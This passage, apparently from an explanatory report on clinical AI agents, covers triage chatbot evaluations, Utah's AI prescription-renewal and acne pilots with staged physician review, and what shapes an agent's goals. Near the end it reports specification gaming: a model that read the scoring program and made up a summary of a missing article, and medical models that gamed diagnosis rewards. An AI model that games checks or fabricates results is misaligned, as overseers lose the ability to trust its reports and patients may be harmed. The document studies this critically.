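The test message told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information provided and to pick a single letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that these instructions strongly affect the measured error rate. They gave the 60 basic cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the format.

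On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17 per cent of the time when given the original message. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50 per cent. It was 21 per cent when the models were given the same rewritten cases but had to answer with a letter.

The graders classified all the free-text misses as recommending care within 24 to 48 hours, but many of the answers were more urgent than that. For suspected ketoacidosis, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check. The graders had to reduce this to one letter. A physician who reviewed some of the answers considered this advice safe and doubted that the asthma case was necessarily an emergency.

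This is good evidence that 52 per cent is not a general failure rate for chatbots. It does not rule out that rate for ChatGPT Health, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the models outside OpenAI's product. In an earlier version of the paper, they claimed that natural conversation corrects triage failures, but they withdrew the claim after the larger experiment suggested the opposite. They now want tests in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted replies, because 60 per cent of the models' free-text answers depended on something the patient had yet to report or check.

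### How sure a system should be before it sends someone to hospital

A triage assistant can also fail because it tolerates too much risk. Suppose a missed emergency is k times as bad as a needless visit, and the patient has a probability p of needing emergency care. Advising them to wait has an expected cost of kp, and sending them to hospital has an expected cost of 1 − p. The assistant should therefore send them whenever:

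p > 1/(1 + k)

If a missed emergency is 10 times as bad as a needless visit (k = 10), the threshold is about 9 per cent. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50 per cent, and if a needless visit is twice as bad as a missed emergency, it is 67 per cent. The system has to use some threshold, and that threshold implies a value for k even if the developer never chose one.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, 2026) estimated these hidden values using the cases from the ChatGPT Health test. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, asked separately for a recommendation, and calculated the k that best fitted both sets of answers. The value varied considerably between models, and even between settings of the same model.

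ChatGPT Health caught 48 per cent of the emergencies and sent about 10 per cent of the other patients to the emergency department. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught between 94 and 100 per cent, with false-alarm rates of 12 to 28 per cent. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50 per cent, with no increase in false alarms.

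That last result suggests that tolerating too much risk was only part of the problem. Lowering a threshold normally catches more emergencies but also raises more false alarms. ChatGPT Health must therefore have missed some patients whom GPT-5-mini could have identified without more false alarms. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that the product may not have weighed missed emergencies against false alarms consistently. They could not investigate further because the tested version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed the product's instructions.

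The models ranked patients well by urgency. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, they assigned the emergency the higher probability 95 to 99 per cent of the time, though all the emergencies in this analysis were versions of the same four cases. In a wider analysis with 40 urgent or emergency cases, the figures for the models shown were 88 to 94 per cent. The simulated GPs separated their patients by urgency much less well, perhaps because they had to find out the facts themselves, whereas these messages supplied everything at once.

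### Ten thousand users

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about their symptoms and 200 of them, or 2 per cent, have an emergency. The 2 per cent is an assumption. With the error rates above, the results would be:

| | ChatGPT Health | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 103 | 0 to 12 |
| People needlessly sent to an emergency department | 980 | 1,176 to 2,744 |

Switching from ChatGPT Health to any of the three other models would catch at least 91 more emergencies. Depending on the model, it would also add between about 2 and 19 needless visits for each extra emergency caught. A health service would therefore prefer any of the three if it considers a missed emergency 20 times as bad as a needless visit, but would keep ChatGPT Health if it considers them equally bad.

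The figure of 103 is probably too high because it applies the miss rate from the asthma and ketoacidosis cases to every emergency. At the 17 per cent rate for all six illnesses, ChatGPT Health would miss 34. Neither figure is a forecast, because nobody knows what mix of emergencies its users have.

Over-triage also sends people to ordinary appointments they don't need. If 5,000 of the 10,000 could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health would tell 3,240 of them to see a doctor. Most people at home have no laboratory results, and in the test cases without them, ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95.3 per cent of patients who could safely stay at home. At that rate, it would tell 4,765 of the 5,000 to see a doctor.

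All these figures count recommendations, which people do not always follow. Marecka and colleagues asked Symptomate's chatbot users what they intended to do. Of those told to look after themselves, 85 per cent planned to do so, but only 24 per cent of those told to go to the emergency room planned to go. If ChatGPT Health's users behaved the same way, only about 23 of the 97 people whose emergencies it recognised would go. Fewer than a third of Symptomate's chatbot users answered the survey, and some may only have been trying out the site, so the true figure could be quite different.

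### What people do with a chatbot's advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) at Oxford tested this part of the process directly in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten invented medical scenarios. Participants chose among five options, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever source they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

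When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 per cent of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

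In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models' replies often included a relevant condition that the participant then left out of the final answer. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, but the model's reply to one recommended emergency care, while its reply to the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

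Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated users chose the right level of care 57.3 per cent of the time, and their results only weakly predicted how people did in the same scenarios. The tests of AMIE, MIRA and the GP agents also used simulated patients, so those tests may overstate how well the systems would do with the public.

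The three models date from 2024, and newer models may ask better questions, but they still make mistakes when they answer alone. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer models on 150 respiratory questions, 50 of them high-risk. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of the high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. The models over-triaged between 5.3 and 7.3 per cent of all 150 questions.

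People also make many mistakes in triage. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave children the same urgency rating as a physician in 53.1 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for ChatGPT 4o and 47.0 per cent for Grok 3. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven models on 39,375 real cases from a Greek emergency department, and the best model agreed with the physicians 61.7 per cent of the time. Disagreement with a physician is not always an error, but these figures show that a chatbot can match current practice without being perfect.

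A triage assistant could hand difficult cases to a clinician if its confidence were lower when it was likely to be wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6 per cent of their answers, including all 23 in which they missed an emergency. More recent models may do better. *ELICITED* (2026), a test in which the model has to ask for information, found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they severely under-triaged a patient. A handover rule based on confidence might therefore work with only some models.

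### Harm without a long plan

Public triage chatbots fully meet the assumption that the system acts without prior review. Patients can reject the advice, but the Oxford participants were poor at judging which suggestions were right. The chatbots also partly meet the assumption that the system's objective is flawed. The danger is that they make a trade-off between missed emergencies and needless visits, and nobody deliberately chose that trade-off. A developer can change it, at least partly, with one sentence of instructions.

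The other assumptions fit much less well. Symptomate plans a few minutes of questions, and ChatGPT Health made its errors in the test in a single reply. Both end with one of a few recommendations. The models have considerable medical knowledge, but they often fail to get the necessary facts from a person or to get the person to act on the recommendation. There is also no sign that they resist correction. Within months, OpenAI had withdrawn or replaced the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested.

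Removing the clinician did not let ChatGPT Health take more kinds of action or plan further ahead. In the 10,000-user example, the 103 missed emergencies would be separate misjudgements, and none would make the next more likely. The total is large because the same weakness affects every user, as it can with a narrow tool. In the cancer stories, by contrast, a single plan harms many people, and each harmful step serves a later goal.

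A triage system that books patients itself could more closely resemble those stories if its developers also gave it an open-ended goal, like the clinic-wide blood-pressure target. For example, a system tasked with keeping a hospital's waiting times short could do so by sending urgent patients home.

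## Prescribing systems and the removal of prior review

A prescription gets a drug to the patient as soon as a pharmacy fills it, whereas a triage assistant's advice has no effect until someone follows it. American states normally allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, but Utah has a regulatory sandbox that temporarily waives certain rules so that companies can test AI products on real patients. Doctronic, which offers a free health chatbot and paid video visits with doctors, was the first company to use the sandbox for prescriptions.

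In 2026, Utah announced a trial of Doctronic's AI for renewing prescriptions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*). The AI can renew a clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose. A physician currently checks each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The plan is to do that check afterwards, and then to drop it for most renewals.

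### A renewal from start to finish

Suppose a man in rural Utah is about to run out of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and has no refills left. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps for such a case. Despite its title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

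The patient creates a free account. Doctronic has to tell him that he is dealing with generative AI, how it will use and share his data, and how he can complain to the state. An outside company then verifies his identity, partly to stop him from opening several accounts to get the same drug more than once.

Next he photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Image-recognition software reads the drug, the dose and the instructions, and compares the name on the label with his own. If this fails, the process ends and he gets an email address for technical support. Otherwise, the system looks him up in Surescripts, a network with records of prescriptions filled by pharmacies. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

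The chatbot then takes a history, confirming what he takes and why. It asks whether the drug is working, whether he has side effects or allergies, and what other medicines and supplements he uses. It also asks about new illnesses and symptoms, and whether he has had the blood tests that people on his drug should have.

If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, the system approves the renewal. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it passes the case to a physician. The man can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the order came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

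Once a patient passes the identity checks, Doctronic's AI can therefore only renew the prescription for one of the three periods or hand the case over. It takes many steps to reach that decision, but almost all of them collect information, and an earlier prescriber has already chosen the drug and dose. MIRA, by contrast, could enter any drug at any dose in its sandbox.

### The list of drugs

The agreement lists 192 drugs and drug combinations. Many treat high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes, asthma or depression, and the list also includes contraceptives, eye drops, vitamins and ordinary painkillers. It contains no controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since removed two entries, leaving 190. One was flecainide, which treats irregular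 heart rhythms but can also cause them. The other contained butalbital, a sedative used for headaches.

Mistakenly renewing apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause a fatal haemorrhage, is much more serious than mistakenly renewing vitamin D. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) therefore proposed additional rules for some drugs. Before each renewal of a blood thinner, the system would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, recent painkiller use and planned operations, and would send the case to a physician if the patient answered yes to any of these. The first renewal would cover only 30 days. The patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days and twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file. Long-term users of prednisone, a steroid, would need a visit after 60 days and then every three months.

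### Renewing without the full health record

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not why a doctor prescribed them or what has happened since. Suppose the man's kidneys have deteriorated and a hospital doctor told him last month to stop taking lisinopril. The old prescription may still look active. The reason for stopping it would be in his EHR, which Doctronic does not need to see, so it has to rely on the man to mention that he was told to stop.

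The memorandum concedes that this gap matters most in chronic disease care, which is what the pilot covers. It also argues that ordinary practice is no better informed. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without a doctor's authorization. In busy clinics, a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent test results.

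In Drug Topics (2026), though, a critic of the pilot points out that a pharmacist, unlike Doctronic's AI, can measure the blood pressure of someone who asks for lisinopril. In its memorandum, the state also acknowledges that the local pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them face to face.

The office considered requiring patients to share their EHR or attend a free video appointment before every renewal. It decided against this, partly because an estimated 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to do one or the other and record why any decline.

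One of the office's arguments for this softer rule is weak. The office says the record would add little safety because the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes blood thinners and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts. In the same memorandum, the office asks for laboratory results before renewals of blood thinners and for a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal of chlorthalidone.

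### Three stages of review

The agreement reduces the physicians' role as more patients use the service:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, after they have gone out |

The state now requires physicians to review 250 prescriptions from a group of drugs before that group can move to stage 2, and the office must still approve the move. Under the old rule, enough reviewed prescriptions for antihistamines and blood-pressure pills could have ended prior review for blood thinners. If 250 renewals were spread evenly over the agreement's nine drug classes, each class would have about 28. Finding no faults in 28 renewals shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the fault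 rate is below about 10 per cent. With 250 faultless renewals in a class, the limit falls to about 1.2 per cent, which would still be high for a drug that can cause a haemorrhage.

The agreement requires Doctronic to measure, among other things, how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum rate. The office now states that a clinical tool ordinarily has to reach a numerical agreement rate before review is relaxed, and that it cannot advance if it falls short.

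Doctronic's AI, the best-known case of an AI meant to prescribe by itself, had not left stage 1 seven months after the launch. As late as October 2026, a physician still had to approve every prescription renewal it filled in, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The first 12-month term ended that month, and any continuation requires a decision by the state.

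### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports its main figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of these recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28 per cent of cases to a physician, who judged the referral appropriate in 69 per cent of them and overly cautious in 31 per cent.

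Some accounts give the agreement as 97 per cent. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that figure is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. The second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information.

At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first physician would accept about 655 of them and question 65. The second would accept about 43 of those 65, leaving 22 renewals that neither physician accepted. The AI would hand over the other 280 requests, about 87 of them unnecessarily.

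The 91 per cent figure is more informative, because seeking a second opinion only on the cases that the first physician questioned can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 accepted renewals, they would probably have questioned some of them, and the share accepted by both physicians could not have exceeded 91 per cent. But the remaining 9 per cent is not an error rate, because a request for more information does not mean that the renewal was wrong.

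The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, as Fierce Healthcare notes, and the sample was small. They also judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If the chatbot failed to ask about a new pregnancy, the physician who read its summary would probably miss it too, and the case would count as agreement. The state has started an independent review. That review would be most useful if its physicians spoke to some of the patients themselves.

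About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that disagreements between the AI and physicians carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. This is reassuring about the pilot as a whole but is weaker evidence about the AI alone, because a physician could stop any bad recommendation before it reached the pharmacy. An outside team that tried to manipulate the system found potential vulnerabilities, which the office considers unlikely to harm typical users.

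Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals, given how many handovers were overly cautious. The trade-off is the same as in triage. Suppose new settings eliminated half of the 87 unnecessary handovers but also a tenth of the 193 justified ones. About 43 more people would get their drugs sooner, but about 19 people whom a physician should have seen would get a renewal instead. Physicians can catch those 19 as long as they still review every renewal first. The state wrote in its data sheet that it was in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

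### Nolla's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering initial prescriptions for acne. Its app diagnoses the condition and starts treatment, so it makes more of the medical decision than Doctronic's AI does, but the drugs it prescribes are much less dangerous.

HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how patients scan their face with the app and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne from clear to severe, takes the patient's health into account, and picks a treatment from eight drugs, all creams or gels. The app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit.

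Only adults in Utah with mild or moderate acne can take part. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that pregnancy and a weakened immune system, among other things, disqualify a patient, and that Nolla must report any harmful reaction to the state within 24 hours. The app cannot prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that causes severe birth defects.

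Two physicians check the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before a pharmacy receives them. The app then prescribes for another 400 patients without prior review, and a physician reviews those prescriptions every week. After that, a physician must review at least 10 per cent of prescriptions each month.

Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, defends this schedule by noting that the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. That is a fair argument for most patients. Someone who gets the wrong cream can stop using it, and a weekly review would find the mistake after a few days. Misdiagnosis is the more serious risk, because a rash that looks like acne may be something else, which a cream will not treat.

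### What a 10 per cent check finds

Suppose 1 per cent of Nolla's prescriptions are faulty, each patient gets one prescription, and the reviewing physician recognises every fault. The figure of 1,000 prescriptions a month in the last row is also an assumption.

| Review | Prescriptions | Faulty | Found before use | Found afterwards | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, beforehand | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
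| All, weekly | 400 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 per cent, monthly | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

These figures are averages. There is a 37 per cent chance that the first 100 prescriptions contain no faults, so finding none in the first stage would be weak evidence that the app is safe. In the last stage, the physician finds about 12 faulty prescriptions a year, and about 108 others go uncorrected unless the patients notice a problem.

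If physicians check a share s of the prescriptions at random and d of them are faulty, the chance that they find none of the faulty ones is roughly:

(1 − s)^d

With s = 0.1 and d = 10, this is about 35 per cent, so the physician would find nothing wrong in about one month out of three. 29 faulty prescriptions must be issued before the physician has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. With the 5 per cent check that the Doctronic agreement allows in its last stage, the number is 59.

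Random checks are much better for measuring how often the system is wrong. After a year, the physician would have reviewed 1,200 prescriptions and found about 12 faults, which puts the true rate between roughly 0.5 and 1.7 per cent. The state could stop the trial if that rate was too high. The checks would therefore protect future patients, but only one in ten of the patients who received a faulty prescription.

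The faults may not be spread evenly. If half of them were among the tenth of prescriptions that looked most doubtful, a physician who reviewed only that tenth would find five faults a month instead of one. This check depends on the software correctly identifying doubtful cases, and in triage tests some chatbots' confidence was a poor guide to which cases those were. It would also distort the estimate of the overall error rate, so a careful programme would need some random checks as well.

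If a review takes two minutes, 1,000 reviews take about 33 hours a month and 100 take a little over 3. Doing only 100 means the company pays for 30 fewer hours of a physician's time, but nine faults go unseen. Many people would accept that for acne cream, but it would be hard to defend for blood thinners, and a monthly check could come after the patient has already taken the pills for weeks.

### Insulin within a physician's limits

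Doctronic's AI cannot manage insulin, because its list contains no injectable drugs and it may not change a dose. UpDoc, another American company, has software that adjusts insulin doses within limits that a physician sets. The physician thus approves a range of actions in advance instead of reviewing each one.

In an invented example, a physician starts a patient on 10 units of long-acting insulin a day. The software may add 2 units after three days of high morning readings, must subtract 4 units after any low reading, and may never raise the dose above 30 units. Reaching the maximum would take ten increases and at least 30 days. If the physician checks the readings every two weeks, the dose can rise by at most 10 units between checks.

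The physician does not have to think through every possible sequence of adjustments, because none can take the dose above 30 units. However, the limits work only if they suit the patient. A dose that was safe last week can be too high for someone who has stopped eating, and low blood sugar can become dangerous within hours.

Insulin dosing is closer to planning than prescription renewal is. Doctronic's AI makes one decision about a drug and the case ends, whereas each insulin dose affects the next reading, which affects the next dose. The horizon is longer and no one reviews each dose in advance, but the action space is very small.

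### The objections and the state's replies

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the board recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, arguing that a renewal is a medical decision because someone has to check whether the drug still works, has caused harm and is at the right dose. Patients who renew without such a check may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

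The state refused to suspend the pilot the next day. Its main reason was that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch, that the AI asks about the same things a physician would, and that patients still have to see a physician at regular intervals.

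That reply addresses the objection only for stage 1, because in stages 2 and 3 the physician's review comes later or not at all. In June, the American College of Physicians acknowledged that physicians were reviewing the renewals for now, but objected to any plan for an AI system to approve them without a physician's review at the time. It argued that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

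*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, points out that many doctors let a prescription run out on purpose so that the patient has to come in, and then use the visit to check other things. Even if an AI does every renewal correctly, patients can lose this appointment. The limit on the number of renewals between visits partly addresses this, but how much it helps depends on how low the state sets it for each drug.

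The commentary also found little pre-launch evidence of how well the system performed. Doctronic had offered the state a study, co-written by its founders, of 500 urgent-care cases. The company's AI and a clinician agreed on the leading diagnosis in 81 per cent of cases and on the treatment plan in 99.2 per cent. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, so the study provides little evidence of how well the AI can judge whether a patient should stay on a drug for another 90 days.

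Responsibility for mistakes is also unclear. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memorandum, the state asked the company to delete the malpractice clause and not to apply the damages limit to renewals. The office now says that companies in the scheme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry insurance or cover the risk themselves, and that patients can still sue.

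Each renewal also carries the name of a licensed physician. The office tells the public that the licensing standards for these physicians are untouched, but under the signed agreement the state will not enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician who is only the named prescriber on a renewal. In stage 3, at least 90 per cent of renewals would go out under the name of a physician who had never looked at them. The patient could sue a company, but the threat of losing a licence, which makes doctors careful about what they sign, would be largely absent.

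John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objected to Nolla's pilot on more general grounds. He told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools should not practise medicine on their own, and that if they do, they should meet the high standards that apply to humans, which he doubts they can. According to TechTarget, Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed a licensing system for medical AI, with common standards that a system must meet before it practises.

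The criticism has changed how Utah runs these trials. The licensing board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the state's AI office. Nolla met the board before its pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the review of its prescriptions. The board's role is advisory, so it has no veto.

### What pushes toward wider tasks

In JAMA Health Forum, the Stanford scholar Michelle Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes a system after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add injectable drugs to its list once the system has proved safe, and that it has talked to regulators in Arizona.

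Utah is also adding companies. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) lists two that the state announced together with Nolla. August AI will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic does, and Expect Fitness will draw up exercise plans for women with pelvic floor disorders. Two large health systems have agreed to run pilots later. Each of these AI systems has a narrow task, so Utah has so far expanded by adding companies and conditions, without giving any single agent a wide choice of actions.

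The shortage of doctors makes such services attractive. Medical Economics (2026) cites a projection that the United States could lack up to 86,000 physicians by 2036. Utah's memorandum links an estimated 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. If easier renewals prevented even a small share of those deaths, the benefit could exceed the harm from some faulty prescriptions. Pavelle attributes about 30 per cent of this nonadherence to difficulties in getting the prescription, but he includes patients who cannot afford the drug, whom faster renewals do not help. The state said in the spring that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it planned to measure most of them in later stages.

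Federal law could still stop the pilots, because Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The companies therefore depend on the FDA not changing its position.

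In January 2026, the FDA also relaxed its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. Under American law, such software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it advises a health professional who can independently review the basis for the advice. The new guidance is more lenient toward software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. This makes it easier to sell software that gives doctors a wider range of advice. The exemption still does not cover software that acts on patients directly, so developers have a reason to keep a clinician in the process.

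The federal health research agency ARPA-H has also started a programme, ADVOCATE, to fund AI agents that manage cardiovascular disease. Treating heart failure, for example, usually means adjusting several drugs over months in response to symptoms and blood tests, which goes well beyond what Utah allows Doctronic's AI to do.

Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, is testing a payment model called ACCESS. It pays organisations to manage chronic conditions with technology, and ties part of the payment to results such as lower blood pressure. An organisation that receives a fixed amount per patient keeps whatever it does not spend on staff, so it has a reason to cut prior review as soon as its regulator allows it. If a physician's review costs $5 and a patient needs 12 adjustments a year, reviewing all of them costs $60, and reviewing a tenth costs $6.

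## Where a clinical agent's goal comes from

A fixed payment per patient gives an organisation a reason to save on staff, but it has no direct effect on the organisation's software. The organisation's aims reach a clinical agent only if someone writes them into its instructions, trains it to meet them, or replaces it with a version that meets them better. A clinical agent's behaviour in a conversation depends on the text its language model learned from, the behaviour its developers rewarded in training, the instructions of the clinic that operates it, the patient's request, and the measure the clinic uses to judge it. The machines in the cancer stories are simpler, because a single fixed objective explains everything each one does.

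### An appointment request

Suppose a man who takes a blood thinner tells a clinic's booking agent that he has been dizzy for two days and would like an appointment next Thursday. Dizziness can be a sign of internal bleeding, which blood thinners make more likely, so he may need to see someone today. In this invented case, the influences on the agent might be:

| Influence | How it reaches the agent | What it favours here |
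|---|---|---|
| Learned text | The model learned to predict a huge range of writing | Asking about bleeding, as a nurse would, or just booking, as a receptionist might |
| Trained behaviour | The developer rewarded some answers more than others | Finishing the task, with some caution about emergencies |
| Operator's instructions | The clinic wrote a prompt that patients do not see | Booking quickly and giving no medical advice |
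| Patient's request | The man typed it | An appointment on Thursday |
| Clinic's measure | Managers keep the version with the best figures | Completing requests without help from staff |

An agent that books the man in for Thursday without asking any questions gives him what he wanted, follows the clinic's instructions and improves the clinic's figures. If he is bleeding, it also delays his treatment by several days. Only the medical text the model learned from, and whatever caution the developer trained into it, make the agent more likely to ask about bleeding first.

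*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi et al., 2026), a benchmark from Amazon, describes a similar hypothetical case. Two agents get the same request and use the booking software equally well. One never asks how severe the symptoms are, while the other asks, notices a risk from the patient's medicines and arranges an urgent remote consultation.

They then tested ten models on 1,200 simulated patients, with 15 tools for tasks such as booking appointments and requesting refills. Every model handled the patient's request adequately in at least 93 per cent of conversations, but the share with adequate triage ranged from 32 to 88 per cent. The agents often acted on administrative requests without any medical screening, although they all had the same instructions to ask clarifying questions when needed and to escalate urgent cases.

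The benchmark's overall score can also favour the wrong agent. It is a weighted average of six ratings from 1 to 5, in which triage has a weight of 1.4 out of 8.3. An agent with the lowest rating on triage and the top rating on everything else would average 4.33, while the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4.25. A manager who compared the two by overall score alone would choose the agent with the lowest triage rating. Vatanparvar and colleagues warn that the overall score is not a safety check and recommend inspecting each rating separately.

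A measure changes an agent only through the decisions people make with it. Suppose the clinic tries two sets of instructions. The agent completes 95 per cent of bookings if it asks no medical questions and 80 per cent if it asks a few, because some patients give up or need a nurse. A manager who goes by completed bookings will keep the version without questions. After several such choices, the agent will behave as if its goal were to avoid medical questions, although nobody gave it that goal.

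Model developers rank some of these influences. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company trains its models to follow its policy on high-risk actions and the application developer's rules about when to ask the user for confirmation. Both outrank the user's messages. If the clinic requires a confirmation before each booking, a patient should not be able to remove that step by asking. The ranking settles conflicts between instructions, but it does not cover a trained tendency to finish tasks, which is not an instruction.

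Some agents put the patient's needs above the patient's request. In Amazon's test, GPT-5.5 refused to give a patient with asthma a beta-blocker, which could have made the patient's breathing worse. Claude Sonnet 5 refused oxycodone, an opioid, to a patient whose record listed buprenorphine, a drug often used to treat opioid addiction.

### Understanding an instruction and acting on it

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification of AI control by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that helps explain why a clinical agent is unlikely to misread "cure the patient". Under explicit control, a system follows orders literally, which is unsafe because a literal reading can require harm. Under implicit control, it uses common sense to interpret orders. Under intention-based control, it models what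 the person probably wants.

Alexander's machine, which ends cancer by launching missiles, is an extreme case of explicit control. A language model is much closer to the other two kinds. It has learned the word "cure" from a vast number of sentences by people who assumed that the patient survives. That condition is part of the word's ordinary meaning, so the instruction doesn't have to state it.

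The ordinary meaning of an instruction helps less when the goal is a number. An agent asked to lower clinic-wide blood-pressure figures, for example, could do so by sending the worst patients elsewhere instead of treating them. Rewards in reinforcement learning are also numbers, and training strengthens whatever behavior raises them.

A model can understand a task and still do something else. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a set of small office tasks, one of which had an empty file where its description should have been. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 understood that it was supposed to summarise an article and noticed that the article was missing. It then read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary.

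Training can produce this behaviour when made-up answers score higher on average than honest reports of failure. Suppose 30 per cent of training tasks are impossible, a successful answer earns 1 point, and an honest report of failure earns nothing. The grader recognises one made-up answer in five and gives it nothing, but accepts the others as successful. An agent that completes all the possible tasks averages 0.7 points if it admits failure on the rest, and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94 if it makes up answers to them.

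The designers could subtract a penalty, λ, whenever the grader catches a made-up answer. If q is the chance of catching one, making up an answer still pays on average as long as:

λ < (1 − q)/q

With q = 0.2, the penalty has to exceed 4 points for honesty to score higher on average, and with q = 0.5 it has to exceed 1. As with the penalty for missed referrals, the right size depends on a probability that the designers may not know. This probability is especially hard to estimate because they would have to count the inventions that the grader missed.

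### Specification gaming in medical training

Researchers have seen specification gaming when training medical models. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), the reward depended on whether the model's list of diagnoses contained the right one. Models began to list rare diseases for every case, since a few training cases did involve them. They also gave vague diagnoses, which the grading model accepted because a broad category matches many diseases.

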